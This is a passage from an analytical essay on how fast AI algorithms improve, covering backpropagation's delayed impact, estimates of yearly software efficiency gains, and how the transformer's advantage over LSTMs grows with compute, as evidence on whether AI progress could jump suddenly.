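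During the 1990s many researchers moved to support vector machines, a classification method that was easier to use and had a better mathematical theory. Hinton later explained the delay in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. He argued that computers had been thousands of times too slow, that labelled datasets had been hundreds of times too small, and that researchers had chosen poor starting values for the weights. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo attribute larger figures to him (computers millions of times too slow and data thousands of times too small) and add a fourth problem, the wrong kind of unit. The figures are clearly rough, but in an interview for Web of Stories, one of the people behind Thinking Machines, a company that made highly parallel computers in the 1980s, similarly recalls that its machine was still "thousands of times too slow" for neural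 networks.

The choice of unit mattered because the error signal is multiplied by each unit's slope as it passes back through the network. Many early networks used a smooth S-shaped unit with a slope of at most one quarter. Over ten layers, these slopes alone shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, so the early layers barely learn unless large weights make up for it. A unit that passes on positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero has a slope of one whenever it is active, so it does not shrink the signal in this way.

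Repeating the 1989 experiment with modern tools gives some idea of how much hardware, data and training techniques each contributed. A 2022 laptop can train the same network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation. On a close copy of the original data, the original method makes 82 errors on 2,007 test images. About seven times as much training data reduces this to 54, modern training techniques reduce it to 32, and both together reduce it to 24. Reducing errors further would probably take a larger network and therefore more compute.

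AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, combined all these ingredients. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as the 1989 digit reader. They trained it on graphics chips, using images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that other researchers had released in 2009. The network used units whose output does not level off as their input grows, and a new method kept it from memorising its training images. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%.

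### How backpropagation does on the four tests

Backpropagation rates well on the size of its gain only if one assumes large networks. A reasonable guess is that it gave a tenfold gain over its nearest rival for the networks of 1986. For modern networks, its gain over any known alternative is probably enormous.

Backpropagation clearly fails the speed criterion. AlexNet came 26 years after the famous paper and 42 years after Linnainmaa's thesis. In between, many groups had to work out better units, starting values and network designs.

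Whether backpropagation crossed a threshold depends on the date. It eventually made it possible to train networks that would have needed an infeasible amount of compute to train by nudging. With 20 million times the compute, AlexNet's six-day training run would have taken over 300,000 years. But there was no hardware overhang in 1986, because the fastest machines were far too slow for the networks on which backpropagation does best.

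Feedback was absent throughout, since a program that reads postcodes or recognises dogs can't help to find a better learning algorithm.

### If nobody had found it until 2012

If nobody had thought of backpropagation before 2012, graphics chips for video games would still have existed, and ImageNet probably would have too, since most of the early contestants in its competition used other methods. Whoever then discovered backpropagation would have had the chips and data to use it immediately.

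AlexNet is the closest thing to a test of this case, because most computer vision researchers had been neglecting neural networks even though they knew about backpropagation. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's error rate of 16.4% without extra training data represented three years of progress at the previous rate when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its inverse. The true size of the jump is uncertain because the ImageNet contest was only two years old and provided very little data on the earlier trend, but all three estimates are well under ten years.

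If backpropagation had been discovered late, it would probably have caused a broader jump than AlexNet did. By 2012 neural networks had already improved handwriting and speech recognition, and those gains would instead have come at about the same time as the gain in vision.

However, the jump might have taken longer to start. Researchers found good units and starting values largely by using backpropagation and seeing where it failed, so anyone who discovered it late would still have had to find many of them. Fast computers would have made this much quicker. An experiment that took three days in 1989 takes 90 seconds on a modern laptop, which allows 960 attempts in a day. It seems plausible that researchers would have made most of 26 years' worth of refinements in two or three years. That would have been a discontinuity across much of AI, but not the start of a fast takeoff, because the resulting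 systems would still have been far below human level and unable to do AI research.

One objection is that this history could hardly have happened. Griewank lists engineers, statisticians and weather forecasters who discovered the reverse mode independently, and control theorists had a closely related method in the 1950s. If an idea is simple and useful in many fields, somebody usually finds it long before the hardware for its best use exists. This makes a large overhang less likely for simple ideas, but it is only weak evidence about ideas that are hard to find.

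Researchers can also know of an idea without using it. Minsky knew of Werbos's method but thought it impractical, and as late as 1991 he was saying that it "cannot learn anything difficult". Chips can therefore get better and datasets larger while most experts dismiss an idea that is already in print.

The effect of an insight depends heavily on what resources are available to use it when it arrives. Backpropagation arrived when there were almost none, and its effect was spread over decades. An equally large insight could have a far more abrupt effect if it arrived when AI was close to human level and data centres were full of chips that could run it immediately.

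### Why the measured trends leave it out

The main measurements of software progress can't show how large an advance backpropagation was, because they begin too late. The data that Ho and colleagues used for language models start in 2012, and the best-known measurements for image recognition start with AlexNet. Every neural network in these comparisons already used backpropagation.

A saving that the old and new methods share does not affect the measured gain. If an older network needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a newer one needs 10, the measured gain is tenfold. Without backpropagation, both might need a million times as much compute, and the measured gain would still be tenfold. Backpropagation is therefore part of the trend's baseline, so the steadiness of software progress since 2012 is no evidence about how large a jump an equally basic new idea would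 cause.

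## How the rate of software progress is measured

Improvements in AI software have no natural common unit, because they can be as different as a new network design, a cleaner set of training texts or a better choice of starting weights. Researchers therefore measure each improvement by how much it reduces the training compute needed. According to Epoch AI, estimates for language models range from about 1.1-fold to about 300-fold a year.

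### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A scaling curve shows how capability rises as developers apply more compute to the same method. Suppose an old method produces a model that scores 50 with 10²⁴ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so 10²⁵ FLOP gives 60. A new method reaches 50 with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP and 60 with 2.5 × 10²⁴. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for compute, the two curves are parallel lines, with the new method's on the left. The old method needs four times as much compute to reach either score, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is four.

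A developer can also use the gain to get a better model for the same compute. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the new method scores 66, which the old method would need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach. That larger number is the new model's effective compute, its training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed older method. If a developer triples its compute in a year when software improves fourfold, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

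A company can measure the gain directly if it has the scaling curve for its older methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the year's gain is a little over threefold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

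A single figure fully describes the gain only if the lines are parallel. In Davidson's example, the new methods' advantage grows with compute, so they give only a 2.5-fold gain when the company tries them at the 2025 scale. Most published estimates assume that the advantage doesn't grow with compute.

Outsiders rarely have a company's scaling curves, so they have to work backwards from released models. They do this in two main ways.

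### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed level

The more direct way is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute required fell. If the first model to reach the level used 10²⁵ FLOP and another reached it two years later with 10²⁴, the compute required fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

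Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured software progress for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They held accuracy fixed at AlexNet's level and found that by 2019 a network could match it with 1/44 of the training compute. On average, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year for seven years. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have made the training about 11 times cheaper.

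Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) compared algorithms and hardware more broadly, covering logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, mathematical optimization and machine learning. In most of these domains, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly small and formed fairly smooth curves, which gives some support to Hanson's view of innovation. But the data were often noisy, so modest jumps would have been hard to see.

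For language models, Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that software improved two- to fivefold a year.

In 2025, Aaron Scher applied the method to a series of capability levels and found a median rate of 16-fold a year, though the rate at one level was about 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess, which also considers other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

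Absurd rates like this can arise when two models with similar scores are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If software improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. More likely, OpenAI's methods were already more efficient than xAI's. Taking the median over many levels keeps such pairs from dominating the result, but a line through three or four models is still weak evidence of a trend.

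### Fitting a statistical model

The other way is to fit a formula relating capability, compute and time to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 with more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They started from the formula for loss in terms of the number of weights and the amount of data, and let each weight and each token count for a little more every year. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.83-fold gain in efficiency per year (1.8 to 5.3).

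At 2.83-fold a year, the reported total gain of 22,000-fold for 2014 to 2023 would take about 9.6 years, so the two figures agree if the period runs from early 2014 to late 2023. Small differences in the yearly rate compound, and over 9.6 years the slow end of the interval gives a total of about 300-fold and the fast end about 9 million-fold. If the transformer's gain was 7.2-fold, it made up about a third of all the progress in the slow case and an eighth in the fast one, measured on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data left the central estimate at threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

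Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by benchmark scores instead of loss. A single benchmark covers too narrow a range for this, since early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. They therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model three units above it scores 95%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, and models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put all the benchmarks on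 one scale. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

To separate software from compute, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

C = k log F + b

Here F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data, because differences within such a family should come from compute alone. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

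With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 units a year, so roughly half of the yearly improvement would have happened with no increase in compute. A developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to get the same 0.297 units from compute alone, so their central estimate is sixfold a year.

That estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to calculate k. It is fivefold with the first Llama models, fourfold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so using their k attributes more of the progress in other models to software. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family is different and trust its result less. A factor of 1 would mean no software progress, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison between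 GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker also fitted a statistical model in 2025 and estimated threefold progress a year. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, gave a best guess of tenfold a year in an Epoch AI newsletter in 2026. His guess also covers post-training, which the other estimates capture only in part.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
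|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language model loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–5.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Scher (2025) | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× median, 20× overall guess | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama families) |
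| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI (2026) | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Ho's main reason for believing in progress of several-fold a year is that different methods all support it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share many of the same models and compute estimates. A rate of tenfold a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier and had a broadly similar design. Ho suspects that most of this gain came from better data, along with improvements whose benefit grows with compute.

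Controlled experiments suggest a lower rate, at least at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from changes to the models. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

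The rate also determines how many years of progress a breakthrough represents. A thousandfold saving equals about six years of progress at threefold a year, ten years at twofold, three at tenfold and less than two at 50-fold. The same insight therefore looks more ordinary when the trend is faster, even though it is just as powerful.

### Why the estimates differ so much

These studies need a release date, a capability score and a training compute figure for each model, and few models have all three. Benchmarks also become too easy within a year or two, so few of them provide a long series of scores.

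Compute is often the weakest of the three, because the leading companies rarely disclose it and outsiders have to guess. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026, as reported in Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Public estimates had typically been too high. An Anthropic employee later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a page on LessWrong. Another user replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

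The industry's largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier, so some of the record-setting models of 2026 used less compute than the biggest runs of 2025. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, and no other explanation seems likely if the term includes better data. But his statement gives no yearly rate. Calculating one would require the compute used for each model and a scaling curve for the older methods.

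Some estimates of software progress may be too low because outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train new models. If they believe that a model used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it used 10²⁶, they underestimate its efficiency by a factor of three. The error cancels out if they overestimated the compute of older models by the same factor, but it hides real progress if they overestimate newer models by a larger factor.

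Differences between companies are another source of error. Statistical models usually assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Suppose one company's methods are five times as efficient as another's, and neither company improves. If the less efficient company reaches some level of performance first and the other follows a year later, the data will show a fivefold yearly gain. If they reach it in the opposite order, the data may show no gain. Epoch AI reports that Whitfill has argued this problem could bias the estimates in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the one in Ho's study.

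Industry-wide trends can hide the same differences. Ho and colleagues found that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, with their rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their test also gave false positives in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments that continues into 2026, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company led the field after its own speed-up, so the industry's record looks like a single trend that no company followed throughout.

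In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so it is unclear whether to count the larger model's training compute too. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute gives a 33-fold saving, but developers had to train BERT first, and training both took 3% more compute than training BERT alone. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models where they could identify them, but developers often don't say how they trained a model.

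The two methods also measure somewhat different things. Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed level shows how fast others catch up with what the leader has already done. Latecomers know the goal is possible, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. None of this helps the leader go further. A company that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to copy its best model cheaply, but not to build a much better one.

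Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how well last year's methods would do with this year's compute, and hardly anyone runs that experiment at full scale. Fast takeoff depends mainly on the frontier rate, because takeoff concerns how quickly the best systems improve on all earlier ones. The catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon competitors would have the same ability. High estimates such as Scher's are therefore weaker evidence about takeoff than they first appear.

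### Loss as a measure of progress

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that avoid some of these problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) proposed that AI companies use pre-training loss as a common measure of progress, and published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's computer code. Loss doesn't run into a ceiling as benchmark scores do, and one fixed test covers the whole period.

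*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Such a bend may have a more ordinary explanation than a great new insight. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements at once and then used computing power it already had. The timing fits well, although gw does not claim certainty. If this is right, a measured trend can jump by several years' worth of progress without any single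 large idea.

Loss can also fall because of more compute, not just better methods, so using it to measure software progress requires a scaling curve to separate the two. It misses everything that happens in post-training as well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index. A forecaster with only the loss figures would have missed most of the progress of those years, and might then have overestimated the speed-up in 2026.

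### Whether benchmarks overstate progress

Benchmark measures of capability include the effects of post-training, but they can overstate software progress if newer models do better on tests than at real work. Most benchmark tasks are tidy problems that a computer can mark, and developers can train their models for that kind of problem.

The writer Ramez Naam made this objection with new data in November 2026. It concerns time horizons, a measure that METR popularized. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. Time horizons rise fairly regularly with scores on the combined benchmark scale, so forecasters convert one into the other. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, a year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

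*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply internal figures of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

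Critics have replied that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Anthropic has not released equally detailed data, so outsiders can't check whether it is ahead. Impossible tasks could make a very large difference. If a quarter of the tasks in a company's records can't be done, perhaps because the instructions are incomplete or the idea being tested is wrong, then even a perfect AI would succeed only 75% of the time and never reach 80%. Real work does include impossible tasks, but a person would fail at them too, so counting them makes the AI look worse than it is.

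Even if Naam's ratios are accurate, they measure a gap in the level of ability, not in the rate of software progress. If benchmarks had always overstated the time horizon 33-fold, the measured growth rate would still be correct. It is too high only if the gap has been growing. Naam argues that it has, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But four months at one company is a short record, and part of the widening may come from the conversion, which forecasters are now applying to models far more capable than the ones they fitted it to.

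In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho had already allowed for some overstatement, guessing that training for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models do carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. Naam's figures are a reason to make a larger allowance, but they don't include training compute, so we can't use them to work out how much larger. A better test would compare the compute needed for an old and a new model that do equally well at the same real work.

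## Whether the transformer was such an insight

The transformer had a visible effect far sooner than backpropagation did. It beat the best earlier translation systems in the paper that introduced it, and three years later OpenAI trained GPT-3, a transformer, with about 14,000 times the compute of the larger original model. The transformer is also the biggest design change in the period the trend studies cover. Estimates of how much it helped vary widely, partly because its advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute.

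### An argument about scaling

In his 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano named kinds of events that would count against his gradualist view. He left out the switch from LSTMs to transformers because "the quantitative effect size isn't that big". Yudkowsky asked whether the switch would have passed Christiano's own test, that an idea must help more than quadrupling the compute. Christiano looked at the translation results in the original transformer paper and found compute savings of about 100-fold for English to German and tenfold for English to French. Both were well above fourfold, and the larger one surprised him.

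A reader later checked these figures and found compute savings ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on which systems are compared. The original results show why. For translation into German, the smaller transformer beat the best earlier system, a combination of several networks, with about a twenty-third of the compute. For French, it did worse than the older systems, and only the larger transformer beat them.

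Another commenter objected that the transformer did what Christiano had said would surprise him, which was to make a method scale when it hadn't before. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million weights, because LSTMs gained little beyond that size. The commenter cited a study of speech models in which a tenfold increase in compute reduced the avoidable part of the loss by about 32% for LSTMs and 36% for transformers. The difference is small for one tenfold increase, but it compounds with each further one.

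Christiano replied that replacing a design that stops improving at about the scale researchers already use would not cause a hard takeoff, his term for a fast one. He thought that would require old methods to stall far below the available scale, for example at 10²⁵ FLOP when researchers have 10³⁰.

A rough calculation supports him, at least for 2017. Training a network of 100 million weights on 20 tokens per weight takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The larger of the two original transformers used about 20 times as much, whereas the gap in Christiano's example is 100,000-fold.

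### Attention before the transformer

The transformer was also a smaller step than the comparison with a plain LSTM suggests. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014, and the combination was popular by 2017. Christiano described the history of the transformer as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention". When he asked Yudkowsky whether adding attention to LSTMs had been a big insight, Yudkowsky said no, but found it hard to judge the transformer itself.

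The transformer also borrowed residual connections, which researchers had developed for image recognition. These add a layer's input to its output so that the error signal can pass back through many layers without fading. Comparing a transformer with a plain LSTM therefore measures the effect of several earlier ideas as well as the transformer's own.

### Small gains in small models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. It starts with ablations, which replace one part of a working model with an older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. The test model was a transformer with 3.6 million weights, and the target loss was 5.3. A model with that loss is very poor, about as uncertain as if it were choosing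 among 200 equally likely tokens, but every altered version could reach it.

No single change gave a twofold gain. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalization to before each layer's main operation. A better optimizer gave 1.67-fold, a newer positional encoding 1.44-fold and a newer kind of unit 1.17-fold. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicts that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this loss, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold. Four of the changes made since 2017 should together have improved efficiency 3.55-fold but improved it only 1.33-fold, so most of the 7.9-fold gain came from the move to the transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring each change separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might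 run far worse than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much of the car's improvement came from the engine.

They then added estimates from other studies for innovations they couldn't easily test. These were twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

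### Why the advantage grows with compute

One possible explanation is that some innovations help more at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. They also trained an early-style transformer without the four later changes. For each design, they plotted the best loss at each level of compute and fitted a curve to the reducible loss, the part that better models could in principle remove. They put the irreducible part at 1.9.

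The reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer, where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces it by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. The early-style transformer's exponent was close to the modern one's, at −0.089, so the benefit of the later refinements seems to change little with scale.

Different exponents make the compute-equivalent gain grow. Write the reducible loss as a₁C^(−α₁) for the old method and a₂C^(−α₂) for the new one. If the gain is G, then the new method reaches the same loss with C/G as the old one does with C:

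a₁C^(−α₁) = a₂(C/G)^(−α₂)

Solving for G gives

G = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If α₂ is larger, the gain keeps rising with compute.

Suppose α₁/α₂ is 0.8, so that G is proportional to C^0.2, where C is the compute of the old method. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If C grows at that pace, G grows by a factor of 4.1^0.2, or about 1.33, each year, so measured efficiency rises by 33% a year even if nobody has a new idea. If the new method's compute grows 4.1-fold instead, the power is α₂/α₁ − 1 = 0.25 and the yearly rise is 42%. The fitted ratio α₁/α₂ is about 0.72, which makes the rise faster.

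| Where the designs are compared | Gain over the LSTM | Kind of transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9× | Modern |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29× | Modern |
| Typical compute in 2017 | About 77× | Not specified |
| Typical compute in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352× | Early style, with too little training data for its size |
| The same | About 1,300× | Early style, with a better balance of size and data |

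Only the first of these gains is well within the range of the experiments. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, which is probably several times the compute used to train the largest LSTM in the experiments.

Other estimates for the years around 2017 are mostly lower. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 paper by Sanderson and colleagues, suggested that the transformer's advantage might depend on scale and put it at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite that paper and also credit Ho and colleagues with a figure of 60-fold, although Ho and colleagues' direct estimate was only 7.2-fold. If the exponents really differ, no single estimate of the transformer's advantage can be right at every scale.

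The difference in scaling exponents between transformers and LSTMs is less certain than the fits suggest. Some earlier studies found little difference in exponents between designs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) separately for each design, and they checked that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens and passed the LSTM's error signal back through only 32. They took the 32-token limit from earlier work on LSTMs, and it may not suit larger LSTMs.

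The experiments also bear on the claim that LSTMs stop scaling. Up to 20.5 million weights, the LSTM improves more slowly than the transformer but doesn't level off. The commenter, however, was talking about LSTMs with over 100 million weights, which the experiments didn't test. According to nostalgebraist, a simpler reason why nobody built a recurrent network as big as GPT-3 is that training it would have taken too much compute.

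An advantage that depends on scale is easy to miss at first. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and below that point the LSTM would be the better design. A researcher who tested a similar idea only on tiny models could reasonably discard it. If the next large insight also depends on scale, the people with the most compute may be the only ones who can recognize its importance.

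### How to divide compute between size and data

A second scale-dependent improvement came from changing how developers divide training compute, C, between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that most of any increase in compute should go towards the network, with the number of weights growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the two should grow at about the same rate. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model the team trained to test it.

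The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules give very different models for the same compute. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use imply about 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens under the Kaplan rule, and about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule.

To estimate the gain from switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule, they assumed the DeepMind formula for loss was correct, used it to calculate the loss of a model built by the Kaplan rule, and then calculated how much compute a Chinchilla-style model would need to match it. By this method, there is almost no gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, because the two rules recommend nearly the same split between model size and training data. The gain is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴.

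The Kaplan estimate was wrong partly because it came from small models and left out some of their weights. nostalgebraist explains that the mistake was hard to notice because the rule misjudged how much extra data would help, but also led developers to add little of it. They kept training on about 300 billion tokens while making their networks larger, so they rarely ran the experiment that would have exposed the error.

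This also suggests that the calculated gain may be too high for real models. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule calls for only 43 billion tokens, but a developer who used 300 billion was already close to the better balance. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe many developers followed.

Developers could adopt the new rule in their next training run without new chips or a new kind of network. Chinchilla had the same design as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, and used about the same compute, but it set a new record on the MMLU test. If an error like this were still present at today's scale, correcting it could produce a sudden gain, but only as large as what the wrong balance was wasting.

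### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at typical 2023 compute. Switching to a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule contributes a factor of 352, and balancing model size and data better contributes a factor of 3.7. The remaining innovations in their total contribute a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture of experts. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain and the better balance for 16%.

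The total of 3,360 is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. The gap is larger in yearly rates, because the two totals cover different lengths of time. A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues found 2.83-fold. Over eleven years, those rates would produce totals that differ by a factor of more than 25. Better data may explain part of the gap, since the 3,360 figure excludes gains from it.

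The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to 2023 means extending its curve about 65,000-fold, to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. To match a well-balanced transformer of 2023, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 170 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the study.

A small error in the exponents therefore has a large effect on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder check gave a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. In every case, the transformer and the change of balance made up most of the total. That makes their large share more believable than any particular multiple, but it is a share of the gain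 from the innovations that the researchers included, not of all software progress.

If the share is roughly right, progress in learning methods was much lumpier than the fitted trend implies. A few large changes produced most of the gains, and the regular growth of compute spread their effects over many years. An observer would see a fairly smooth improvement in efficiency and might attribute it to a steady supply of new ideas.

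### The choice of reference algorithm

Scale dependence also means that software progress has no single rate. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods every year and differ only in having more compute. Their gain over the reference algorithm rises by about 63% a year if the reference is an LSTM, but if it is an ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, the gain is twofold every year, so its growth rate is zero.

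Both results are correct. The choice of reference only affects how much of the models' improvement counts as software and how much as compute. Suppose a developer increases its training compute from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. A transformer gains more from the extra compute than an LSTM would. Measured against the LSTM, that difference looks like better software, although the developer only increased compute.

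The two descriptions lead to different forecasts if the growth of compute changes. In this example, software would not improve at all on a fixed amount of hardware, but someone who has measured 63% a year against the LSTM might expect it to keep improving at that rate. The difference matters greatly for arguments about AI systems that improve software on existing chips.

Outsiders usually rely on older references, so their figures may mix the gains from new ideas with the delayed benefits of old ones. Testing last year's best method at this year's compute would avoid this problem.

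### The four tests

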